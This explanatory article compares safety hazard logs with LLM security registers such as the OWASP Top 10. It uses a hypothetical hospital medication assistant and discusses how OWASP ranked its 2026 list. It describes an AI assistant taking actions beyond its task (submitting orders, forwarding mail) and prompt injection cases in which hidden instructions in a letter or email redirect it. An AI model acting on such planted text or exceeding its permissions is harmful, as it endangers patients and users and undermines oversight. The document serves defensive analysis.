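# Misinformation, overreliance and excessive agency in LLM security lists, and duplicate entries in hazard logs

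## What do hazard logs and LLM security lists record?

A hazard log is safety engineers' record of the ways a system could hurt someone. A security register is the equivalent record for a security team, which usually worries about attacks. Applications that use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, give both teams the same problems. An LLM can produce the same false statement whether or not an attacker induced it. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely read security list, has entries for misinformation and for excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs), and neither problem requires an attacker. Safety engineers have long recorded problems of this kind under other names, so one problem can end up with two entries, two ratings and two groups of people working on it.

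### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an LLM assistant on its wards. The assistant reads patient records, including test results and letters from outside doctors, and drafts medication orders. It should leave submitting them to a clinician, but whoever set it up gave its account permission to submit orders too, so a draft can become an active order without a clinician looking at it. A pharmacist reviews each order before a nurse gives the drug.

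A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In this example, it is a wrong dose in an active medication order. Nobody has been hurt yet, and nobody will be if the pharmacist catches the error. The *accident* is the harmful event itself, in which the patient receives the wrong dose and is harmed.

A *cause* is an event or condition that brings the hazard about, whether or not anyone intends it. The model might read a weight in pounds as kilograms, so that a 154-pound patient gets a dose for someone more than twice as heavy. It might make up a dose. Or someone might slip a line into a referral letter telling the assistant to raise the dose. This is *prompt injection*, input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. All three causes can produce orders that look the same.

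A *safeguard* is anything that prevents a hazard or limits its harm. Security teams usually call it a control. The pharmacist's review is a safeguard that works once the wrong order exists, while removing the permission to submit orders would work earlier.

The security vocabulary only partly overlaps with this. A *threat* is a way someone could deliberately cause a loss, so the doctored letter is a threat but the misread weight is not. MITRE's *About CWE* gives the usual definition of *weakness*, a condition in a software, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities (openings that an attacker can exploit). The assistant's unneeded permission is a fair example, since it does no damage until something else goes wrong. The *weakness* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes a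 much looser definition, a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". A safety engineer could accept that wording unchanged, and would probably list the permission among the causes of the hazard.

### Inside a hazard log

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) is a procedure for people who buy and run military equipment, but most of it would apply to other equipment too. It is unusually explicit about what belongs in a log. It takes its definition from Def Stan 00-056, a British defence standard on safety, which describes a hazard log as the "continually updated record of the Hazards, accident sequences and accidents" of a system, along with information on how the project manages the risk of each.

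An accident sequence is the path from a hazard to an accident. One sequence in the hospital could be that an order with the wrong dose becomes active, the pharmacist misses the error, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient collapses. The log covers what could conceivably happen as well as what already has, and the project keeps it up to date for as long as the system exists.

The Ministry suggests five parts for a hazard log. The introduction describes the system, its intended use and its safety requirements. It also defines severity categories for accidents, probability categories, each with a numerical value, and a scheme that combines severity and probability into a risk class. The next part, the accident data, gives each accident a reference number, a short description, a severity category and targets for how improbable it must be, and lists the hazards that can lead to it.

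The hazard data follow, and here the wording matters. The Ministry wants each hazard described by the functions or components involved and the states they are in. "Wrong dose in an active medication order" passes that test. "The AI hallucinates" does not, because a hallucination (fluent output with no basis in fact) is an event on the way to the dangerous state. Besides the description, each hazard entry holds:

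- the severity of the related accident and the probability targets that go with it;
- a predicted probability;
- a statement on whether the risk needs further reduction, and by what means;
- the action the project took, or its reasons for taking none;
- a reference to the full analysis.

The fourth part briefly states the risk class of the whole system and should be understandable on its own. The last part is a journal, which contains the date the log began, the entries people made in it, and references to analyses and committee minutes. An auditor can use it to reconstruct what the project decided, when and why. The Ministry concedes that some people find the name "hazard log" misleading because the log contains so much else.

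The Ministry divides each probability target in the hazard data into a random element and a systematic element, and asks for a predicted probability only for the random one. Random failures include parts wearing out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design, and engineers traditionally deal with them more by following stricter development rules (a higher "Safety Integrity Level") than by estimating how often they will occur. An LLM that writes a wrong dose in one draft out of several thousand does not fit neatly into either category. No part has worn out, yet the error occurs intermittently, much as a random fault would, and a tester could measure its rate.

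### How a security register differs

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) contains a comparable template for security. Each row of its cybersecurity risk register has an identifier, a priority, a description of the risk, a category, estimates of likelihood and impact, an exposure rating, the type, cost and description of the response, an owner, and a status.

On the security side, each row records a scenario, which in full runs from the source of the threat, through an event and a vulnerability, to the affected asset and the resulting damage. In a hospital, for example, one row might describe an outsider hiding an instruction in a referral letter, an AI assistant with permission to submit orders following text that it should only read, an order going out with the wrong dose, and a patient being harmed. A hazard log splits this scenario into linked entries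 for the hazard and the accident, and the doctored letter is only one cause among several. The links can be many-to-many, since a wrong dose can lead to more than one kind of accident and most accidents involve more than one hazard. A security team that thinks of three ways to plant the instruction may therefore write three rows where the safety team has a single hazard.

The two records also rate risks differently. NIST combines likelihood and impact into "exposure", which it defines at one point as the product of the two. If the hospital expected one successful attack of this kind every fifty years, with damage of £1 million, the exposure would be £20,000 a year. Staff then rank the register's rows by exposure. In the UK Ministry of Defence procedure, the project team sets probability targets based on the severity of the accident, then checks whether the system meets them. Both methods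 use severity and probability, but a "high" rating in the register has no fixed equivalent in the log.

NIST assigns each row a risk owner, who is accountable for keeping that risk within the organisation's requirements. The Ministry assigns owners to safeguards instead. It holds that a hazard's safeguards usually belong to different people, so the hazard has no single owner apart from whoever has overall authority. In the hospital, the chief pharmacist might own the review of orders, and the IT department might own the assistant's permissions. An administrator maintains the log, and everyone else can only read it.

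Security registers can include accidents as well as attacks, so they overlap with hazard logs. NIST uses the word "threat" for natural and accidental events as well as hostile ones. In its own sample scenario, a construction crew accidentally cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and puts a company's financial systems out of action. A hospital that followed this guidance could properly enter the misread weight in its security register.

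### The published catalogues

For their records, both teams can draw on catalogues, which are published lists of attacks, weaknesses or risks, and check whether each entry applies to their organisation. A catalogue's coverage of the hospital's problem depends a good deal on whether its makers considered only attackers.

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a knowledge base that covers only what attackers do to AI systems and how to counter it. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, bases the entries on attacks observed in the real world and on demonstrations by security teams (MITRE, 2023). The July 2026 data release of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) lists sixteen tactics, which are aims an attacker might have, such as stealing data or keeping a foothold in a system. The description of each tactic begins with the words "The adversary". MITRE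 now updates ATLAS monthly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project with industry, which also widened the coverage of LLMs and AI agents.

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the same restriction. It classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It expressly excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The taxonomy covers the doctored referral letter, under indirect prompt injection, but not the misread weight.

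NIST AI 600-1 lists a similar number of risks but has a very different scope. Its full title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), and it is a companion to NIST's general framework for AI risk. Its twelve risks of generative AI range from help with weapons to copyright infringement. NIST counts human misuse, "adversarial or not", among the sources of risk, alongside the model's design and operation. One of the twelve risks is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model states with confidence. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Another of the twelve includes users' over-reliance on AI systems.

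The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, is harder to classify. This community list describes flaws in software and hardware without describing an attacker, and the flaws exist whether or not anyone attacks the product. But its purpose is security, since it lists flaws that, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, can lead to exploitable vulnerabilities.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of ten security risks. It first published the Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023. The edition labelled 2025 came out in November 2024, and the 2026 edition in August 2026. An open community within the foundation produces the list, and OWASP (2026) credits the latest edition to hundreds of AI security experts. The list is meant for developers, software architects and security teams, who can use it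 to decide what to deal with first. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. Although it is a security list, it also covers harm that doesn't involve an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the page on that entry from the previous edition, states explicitly that such harm can occur.

Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate list for agentic applications, which are LLM systems that plan and act with some independence. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces its ten entries. Many are attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal or poisoning its memory, but cascading failures and rogue agents can occur without an attacker. According to the software vendor Respan, the agentic list applies when a model acts by calling tools, with consequences downstream, rather than serving as a component of an application.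 The hospital assistant is roughly on the border between this list and OWASP's list for LLM applications, because its designers meant it to be a component but an unnecessary permission lets it act.

The 2026 edition of the LLM list has the same ten subjects as the 2025 edition, though eight changed places and system prompt leakage became a broader category, hidden context exposure. The order below follows Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The descriptions condense those in SC Media, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and OWASP's 2025 pages.

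| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data escaping through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Weak points in outside models, data and other components |
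| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Manipulation of data or models to plant backdoors or biases |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Disclosure of system prompts and other instructions not meant for users |
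| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the layer that searches documents and memory for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Too little checking of the model's output before other software uses it |

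## Which OWASP entries describe harm that needs no attacker?

An entry on OWASP's list is *safety-like* if the harm it describes could still occur when nobody wants to cause a loss and the system, its users and its data are otherwise unchanged. A safety team would recognise the problem and may already have it in the hazard log.

The question is about harm rather than flaws, since a program that runs any command it receives is badly designed even when nobody sends it a hostile one. OWASP's headings are not a reliable guide, because OWASP lists its examples under "Example Attack Scenarios" even when they involve no attacker.

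### Ten entries without an attacker

Data and model poisoning comes closest to needing an attacker by definition. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* describes data that someone has manipulated "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". If a clerk mistypes doses in hospital records used to train a model, the model may still learn the wrong doses, but that is a data-entry error, not poisoning in OWASP's sense. Hidden context exposure is similar. According to Respan's summary, the 2026 entry covers unauthorised extraction of a system's hidden instructions, and the leak matters for security when it makes an attacker's work easier.

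Several other entries cover harm that can also happen by accident. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure typically occurs when a user enters personal or financial data by mistake and the model later reveals it to somebody else. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches hacking skills, describes a leak in which a document search covers a shared drive that should never have been indexed. These leaks belong in a hazard log if the project counts loss of privacy as harm. Improper output handling mostly concerns hostile code that passes through a model into a browser or server, but a model could also write a faulty deletion command unprompted, and other software could run it without checking it.

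Even prompt injection no longer strictly requires an attacker. On the *LLM09* page of the 2023 list, OWASP summarises it as occurring when "an attacker manipulates a large language model (LLM) through crafted inputs". The 2025 definition does not mention an attacker and covers prompts that alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Under the newer wording, a referral letter that innocently asks the ward doctor to double the evening dose could count, if the assistant took the request as addressed to itself. The usual examples are still attacks, though, and "prompt injection" below refers to an attack.

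So a strict reading of the test leaves very few entries that always need an attacker. Misinformation and excessive agency stand out all the same, because OWASP wrote the accidental case into the entries themselves. Unbounded consumption is on the border. The three have moved around a good deal between editions, as Respan's comparison shows:

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (called Overreliance in 2023) | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
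| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Unbounded consumption (called Model Denial of Service in 2023) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |

A register entry labelled only "LLM06" is ambiguous, because the identifier meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Respan recommends recording the edition with every identifier, which seems like the minimum a team should do.

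### From overreliance to misinformation

The 2023 list had no entry for misinformation, but it had one for overreliance, which OWASP described as a failure with two parts. An LLM produces something wrong in an authoritative tone, and "people or systems" trust it without oversight or confirmation. Harm requires both parts, since a false answer does no damage if the reader checks and rejects it, and blind trust does none if the answer is right.

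Two of OWASP's four scenarios involve an attacker. In one, a malicious actor feeds misleading information to an LLM that a news organisation uses to write articles. In another, a developer trusts a coding assistant's suggestion of a library that does not exist and installs a malicious package, which someone must have planted. The other two scenarios mention no attacker. An LLM plagiarises unintentionally and causes copyright trouble, and a software team accepts insecure default settings from its coding assistant. The insecure settings only partly fit the category, because the flaw arises innocently but would normally cause a loss only if an intruder exploited it.

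For the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the Overreliance entry Misinformation and changed its subject to false or misleading output that appears credible. OWASP lists hallucination as a major cause, along with biases from the training data and incomplete information. The entry still covers overreliance as "a related issue", which makes the impact worse when users put incorrect data into decisions without enough scrutiny. Respan fairly describes the change as a move from user behaviour to the output itself. The old entry identified the person who fails to check, but a team working from the new title could easily put all its effort into the model and overlook that person.

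The advice changed less than the title. Both editions recommend fine-tuning, cross-checking against trusted sources, automatic validation, warnings to users and better interfaces. The 2025 page drops the suggestion to split a complex task among several agents. It adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It also recommends training users and having human reviewers who are specifically trained to avoid overreliance.

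Most of the examples on the 2025 page involve no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers wrong information, and the airline lost the resulting lawsuit. ChatGPT invented legal cases that caused trouble in court. Health chatbots suggested that experts were still debating treatments that had no support. In each case, a user asked an ordinary question and someone relied on the answer.

The clearest example is a hypothetical case in which a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP says the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker" and blames insufficient oversight and reliability. It justifies including the case on a security list by saying that the company risks reputational and financial damage even without an active attacker. A hazard log would record the same event because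 of the harm to patients, so two teams that agreed on every fact could still list the loss as a lawsuit in one record and an injury in the other.

### When nobody reads the answer

OWASP widened the entry again in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it now includes incomplete output and covers cases where the output misleads an automated workflow or an agent, not just a person. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of security testing software, quotes OWASP's warning that once people or software act directly on a model's output, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

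Invicti argues that the 2025 entry treated the problem mostly as users trusting fluent text too much, and that this had become too narrow. The criticism is reasonable, although the 2023 entry already included systems that trust false output. Such systems had since become more common. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant assigned to find and report faults invents a vulnerability and files a ticket marked critical, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it.

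In that story a person eventually finds the mistake. HackerDNA points out that when an automated workflow consumes the same wrong answer, no one reviews it. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from SecureFlag, which trains developers in secure coding, describes how this tends to go wrong in applications built around agents. The model misstates the current condition of something, such as an account or an order, and the next tool acts on the misstatement, which could lead to an improper refund or a skipped safety check. SecureFlag recommends that the application look up the actual state in an authoritative source before any irreversible action, rather than take it from the conversation. The hospital could do this by having its ordering software read the patient's weight, with its unit, from the scale's own record each time it receives a draft.

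SecureFlag also notes that attackers can induce false output with ordinary-looking claims. A customer could get a refund by falsely telling a shop's AI assistant that a parcel never arrived, with no hidden instruction in the message. An honest customer who didn't know that a neighbour had taken in the parcel would make the same claim and get the same refund, so this harm doesn't need an attacker. Checking the delivery record would prevent both refunds.

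### The border with neighbouring entries

False output can result from an attack that has its own entry on the list, so OWASP needs a rule for dividing the cases. Respan reports that the 2026 edition assigns checks on model input to prompt injection, wrong output to misinformation, and unsafe use of output to improper output handling. For the hospital assistant, a line planted in a referral letter would fall under prompt injection, and a dose that is wrong for the patient would fall under misinformation. If the pharmacy's software treated part of a drafted note as a command, that would be improper output handling, and it could cause harm even if the note were medically correct.

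SecureFlag, whose definition of misinformation matches the 2026 one almost word for word, treats poisoning, like injection, as a separate risk with its own entry. Misinformation covers the *resulting failure mode*, a false representation that leads to a harmful decision or action. Under this rule, one event can correctly have two entries. The doctored letter belongs under prompt injection, and the wrong dose it causes belongs under misinformation. The misread weight belongs only under misinformation, because no attack preceded it.

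A successful prompt injection can cause harm without producing misinformation, as when an injected instruction makes a model forward a patient's file to an outside address. A register would therefore be wrong to file every injected action under misinformation. It would also be wrong to treat all false output as a sign of injection.

The boundaries between entries have also shifted over time. OWASP placed insecure code from coding assistants under overreliance in 2023 and under misinformation in 2025. According to Respan, it extended improper output handling to cover such code in 2026. HackerDNA now lists invented package names under supply chain. OWASP's changes reflect a different view of where the remedy belongs, rather than a change in the code itself.

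### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes harm that can occur with or without an attacker. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The first common trigger it lists is hallucination, caused by a poorly performing model or a harmless but badly worded prompt. The second is an attacker injecting instructions, directly or through a compromised tool or another agent.

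OWASP lists three root causes of excessive agency: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality is what the model's tools can do, permissions are what other systems allow those tools to do, and autonomy is how much happens without a person's approval. OWASP illustrates all three with a personal assistant that should only summarise incoming email, but the tool the developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, which make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

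| Root cause | Another of OWASP's examples | Remedy for the mailbox | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | Choose a tool that can only read mail | The ordering tool includes a "submit" function |
| Permissions | A tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an account that can also write to it | Log in with read-only access | The assistant's account has the right to submit orders |
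| Autonomy | An application deletes a user's documents without asking | Make the user review every message and press "send" | A draft becomes active without a clinician looking at it |

The mailbox example involves an attacker, but even without one, the same assistant could misread a colleague's request and send a confidential message to the wrong person. Every remedy in the table would work just as well in that case, because none of them depends on why the model went wrong. That is presumably the point of the phrase about malfunction, and it makes this entry very useful to a safety team. For example, removing the assistant's right to submit orders stops it from activating a wrong dose by itself, whatever caused the error, while a filter for injected instructions does nothing about a misread patient weight.

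The three remedies differ in strength. A tool without a send function cannot send anything, even if nobody is paying attention. Requiring the user to press "send" only helps if the user reads the message first, which brings back the problem of overreliance. Similarly, if the hospital removes the assistant's permission to submit orders and has clinicians submit its drafts instead, a clinician may still sign an order for the wrong dose without reading it.

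OWASP separates these preventive measures from monitoring and rate limiting, which only limit the damage. Capping outgoing messages makes sense for a mailbox, where an attacker may want hundreds of documents, but a similar cap on orders would help much less on a hospital ward, where a single order can be fatal.

Respan reports that the 2026 edition keeps the definition and the three root causes, and puts more weight on enforcement outside the model. Ordinary program code holds the credentials, and each privileged request goes through a rule-based check when it runs. The project's leaders advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody does fool it. This advice applies equally well when the model makes a mistake that no attacker caused. Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth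 told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that a team can make permissions deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. Safety engineers reason in much the same way when they fit a mechanical stop to a machine instead of relying on its control software.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagreed with the emphasis on restriction in the same article, arguing that a system can repair itself only if its AI has enough agency to do so, and that restricting agency for safety makes the system less capable and less secure. Maccherone prefers fast feedback on failures to more approval steps. The argument has some force where mistakes are minor and reversible, as in much software maintenance. It is weaker for medication, where a patient might be injured before anyone notices the mistake.

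It also exposes a problem with the word "excessive". OWASP judges excess against what the task needs. If the hospital decided that submitting routine orders was part of the assistant's job, the permission would no longer be excessive, but it would let through the same wrong doses. A reviewer could still object to the missing approval step, because OWASP counts high-impact actions without independent approval as excessive autonomy. Redefining the assistant's job doesn't remove the hazard, so a safety team would want it in the log either way.

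### Unbounded consumption

This entry only partly describes harm that needs no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP defines it by what uncontrolled use enables attackers to do. Respan adds that OWASP sees its defining feature as an attacker's ability to spend almost nothing and make the victim spend a lot. Copying a model to steal it also needs an attacker.

Runaway costs and a blocked service can occur without an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that a failed step may keep repeating. Whether an attacker is behind it or the agent is caught in a loop, the budget runs out and the service gets worse for everyone else. Cohen's proposed limits on steps, time and spending work in both cases. For the hospital, this would become a safety matter if the wards had come to depend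 on the assistant and its failure delayed urgent orders; otherwise the harm would be only financial.

### Four parts in one accident

Overreliance, misinformation, excessive agency and prompt injection appear on the same kind of list, in the same format, as though they were four risks of one type. In an accident they do different jobs. The misread weight shows how, if the hospital's safeguards fail one after another:

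1. The assistant takes the patient's weight in pounds for kilograms. This is the *trigger*, the event that starts the sequence.
2. It drafts a dose that is far too high and presents it as right for this patient. Stating something false is the *failure mode*, the way in which the component goes wrong, and OWASP's name for it is misinformation.
3. The assistant's account has permission to submit orders, so the draft becomes active. The permission is an *enabling condition*, a design feature that lets a trigger do damage, and it falls under excessive agency. The hazard now exists.
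4. The pharmacist has seen hundreds of accurate drafts and approves this one without recalculating the dose. A human safeguard has failed through overreliance.
5. The nurse gives the drug and the patient is harmed.

If someone tampers with the referral letter, prompt injection replaces the misread weight in step 1, and everything from step 2 onwards can stay the same. The permission is dangerous even without an attacker, and the pharmacist cannot tell from the order whether there was one.

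Many accidents lack one or more of these parts. The mailbox attack needs a trigger and an enabling condition, but no false statement or inattentive reviewer. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot made a false statement but took no other action. That case also doesn't fit the description of overreliance as a failed safeguard. Unlike a pharmacist, who has a duty to check orders, a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about its refund policy has no duty to check the answer. It would be odd for the airline's risk assessment to treat customers as part of its quality control.

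Whether an entry is a failure mode or a trigger also depends on which component is being analyzed. When one agent passes its output to another, a false statement by the first is a failure mode of that agent and a trigger for the one that acts on it. An analyst who doesn't choose the component before assigning the labels may well record the same false statement twice.

### What safety engineers call the same things

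System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it when it should, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or lets it run too long. For example, an assistant that submits a wrong dose gives a command it should not, while one that submits the right dose before a pending kidney test comes back gives the command at the wrong time.

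Excessive agency fits this method well because it adds to the commands the assistant can give. If the assistant cannot submit orders, the analyst has no unsafe "submit" by the assistant to consider. For the commands that remain, the analyst asks why the assistant might give them wrongly. One standard answer is that it has a wrong picture of the process it controls, which is very close to SecureFlag's account of misinformation in agents. Another is that it received bad input, and the analyst can list prompt injection as one cause of that, alongside a faulty scale or a typing error. The analysis is the same whether or not anyone intended the bad input.

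Overreliance is a form of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use that the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The typical case is a tired clinician with no hostile intent who signs drafts unread although the manual forbids it. The designer cannot dismiss this as the clinician's fault. In safety practice, the preferred order is generally to remove a danger by design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and training. OWASP's 2025 page on misinformation lists risk communication and user education alongside automatic validation, with no order of preference, so a team in a hurry could choose a disclaimer and consider the entry dealt with.

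Much overreliance comes from *automation bias*, a tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as the pharmacist does in step 4. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when the assistant leaves out an allergy and the pharmacist has stopped looking for them. The earlier OWASP entries deal almost entirely with commission. The 2026 edition also covers omission, because its definition includes *incomplete* output.

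A risk estimate depends heavily on how often people make these errors, but neither OWASP's 2023 text nor its 2025 text gives a rate at which users accept false output. Both give examples instead. These show that overreliance happens, but a safety team cannot use them to estimate the probability that the pharmacist misses a wrong dose.

The hospital could measure that itself in a simulation by putting drafts with known errors into a practice queue and counting how many the pharmacists approve. Pharmacists miss some errors whoever drafted the order, so a comparison group would need to review the same orders without knowing that an assistant wrote them. Only the difference between the groups reflects trust in the assistant. The simulation would probably still overstate how well the safeguard works, since people who know they are being tested tend to check more carefully than they would at the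 end of a night shift.

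## Do incident records support treating these entries as security risks?

OWASP based the first editions of its list on practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first ranked them. In 2026 the project checked that judgement against records of actual failures for the first time. The records give good reason to take misinformation and excessive agency seriously, but they are less useful for deciding whether either is a *security* risk, because the answer depends heavily on what each database accepts as an incident.

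### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. These records counted for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters. The project leaders said they gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the voters. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and the records differ widely.

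If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both the vote and the incident data, as Invicti's account suggests, OWASP can't have produced the published order by simply averaging the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but fell outside the top ten in the incident data, so its average under OWASP's weights would be 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind sensitive information disclosure at 2. OWASP presumably combined scores of some kind, so that a wide lead in the vote could outweigh a low rank in the data. A team that wants to know how often something goes wrong needs the incident counts, because the final rank mixes them with opinion.

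Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Several of the other commentators below work for companies that sell security products or tests. Some of their claims go beyond the counts, though these affiliations are no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

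### Where the vote and the data disagreed

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, a gap Invicti calls the widest on the list. The entry ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025, and Invicti thinks that is probably still too low.

Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: the model will be fooled, the question is what breaks*, plausibly explains the gap by saying that people who work in security are used to thinking about attackers, so they underrate failures that have none. But Mend.io, which sells application security tools, also asserts that the most expensive failures are the ones without an attacker. Invicti and ReversingLabs describe incident counts, which don't measure cost. The misinformation category doesn't show whether an attacker was involved either, because it also includes cases such as a customer getting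 a refund by lying to a shop's AI assistant about a missing parcel.

The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency, and Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that they agree most clearly on that entry. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: What Actually Changed* (Citadelo, 2026) reports that OWASP has the highest confidence in a different entry, sensitive information disclosure. The agreement is some evidence for both entries, but weaker than if the vote and the data were independent. Practitioners read incident reports, and a few well-known cases could have influenced their votes.

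Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list, from tenth to sixth, as Citadelo notes. Excessive agency rose three, from sixth to third, though some press reports, including Invicti's, call this the biggest climb. Mend.io attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the practitioners' vote, so it is not evidence that such incidents are becoming more common.

### Why prompt injection is rare in the data

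OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This could well be true, but it is hard to test, since the same explanation could be given for almost any rare event. A fair test would compare organisations that spend heavily on defence with similar ones that don't. If OWASP is right, the second group should suffer far more successful attacks.

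The explanation also fits poorly with other statements from the project. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better models can't explain the low count. Limits on the assistant's permissions could, because an injected instruction that the assistant isn't allowed to carry out leaves little to report. But excessive agency ranked high in the same data, which means that many systems lacked such limits, and injections should have succeeded there. Most of the excessive agency incidents may have involved no attacker, or they may have included attacks that the classifiers did not count as prompt injection.

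The low count is not enough to support Citadelo's conclusion that attackers are exploiting prompt injection less and less often in live systems, because OWASP had no earlier counts to compare it with.

Other, more mundane explanations concern how people write and sort incident reports. Someone who reports an incident usually starts from the damage, such as a leaked file or a wrong order, and may never find the hidden sentence that caused it. If the classifiers gave each record only one category, an injection that ended in a leak might count only as sensitive information disclosure. Also, 1,075 records had too little detail to sort, and a good many of those could be injections if people who report attacks leave out details to avoid helping imitators. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Citadelo describe the method, but none names the databases, gives an error rate for the classifiers or says whether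 a record could count under several entries.

OWASP's own diagram of the ten entries makes the first of these explanations more plausible. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide, describes the diagram as a set of rings, with an attacker's ways in on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. Prompt injection is a way in, whereas sensitive information disclosure is naturally an impact. If reports start from the damage, they will record more incidents under impacts than under ways in, even when an injection started the sequence.

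### The GitHub advisories study

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check, because people assigned its categories and could give each case several. It is a study of GitHub Security Advisories, public notices of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each notice lists the affected package and versions, the severity, and the CWE number for the type of weakness.

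A keyword search of the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 found 295 that referred to LLM-related components. Some concerned general software only loosely connected to LLMs, so the researchers reviewed all 133 affected packages and excluded 33, which accounted for 35 advisories. They then drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260.

Two of the researchers then independently assigned each advisory in the sample to one or more entries on OWASP's 2025 list, or to "miscellaneous" if none fitted. Before they discussed their disagreements, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.95. Both statistics measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. They estimate chance differently, and kappa tends to be lower when most of the categories are rare, which probably explains much of the gap. Agreement is good by either measure, which shows that the two researchers applied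 their guidelines consistently, although they could still have shared a mistaken view of what an entry covers.

Supply chain was the most common category, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Neither misinformation nor system prompt leakage appeared. The table compares four entries with OWASP's results.

| Entry | OWASP's vote | OWASP's incident data | GitHub sample of 100 | 2026 rank |
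|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Near the top | Near the top | 17 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 20 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 0 | 7 |

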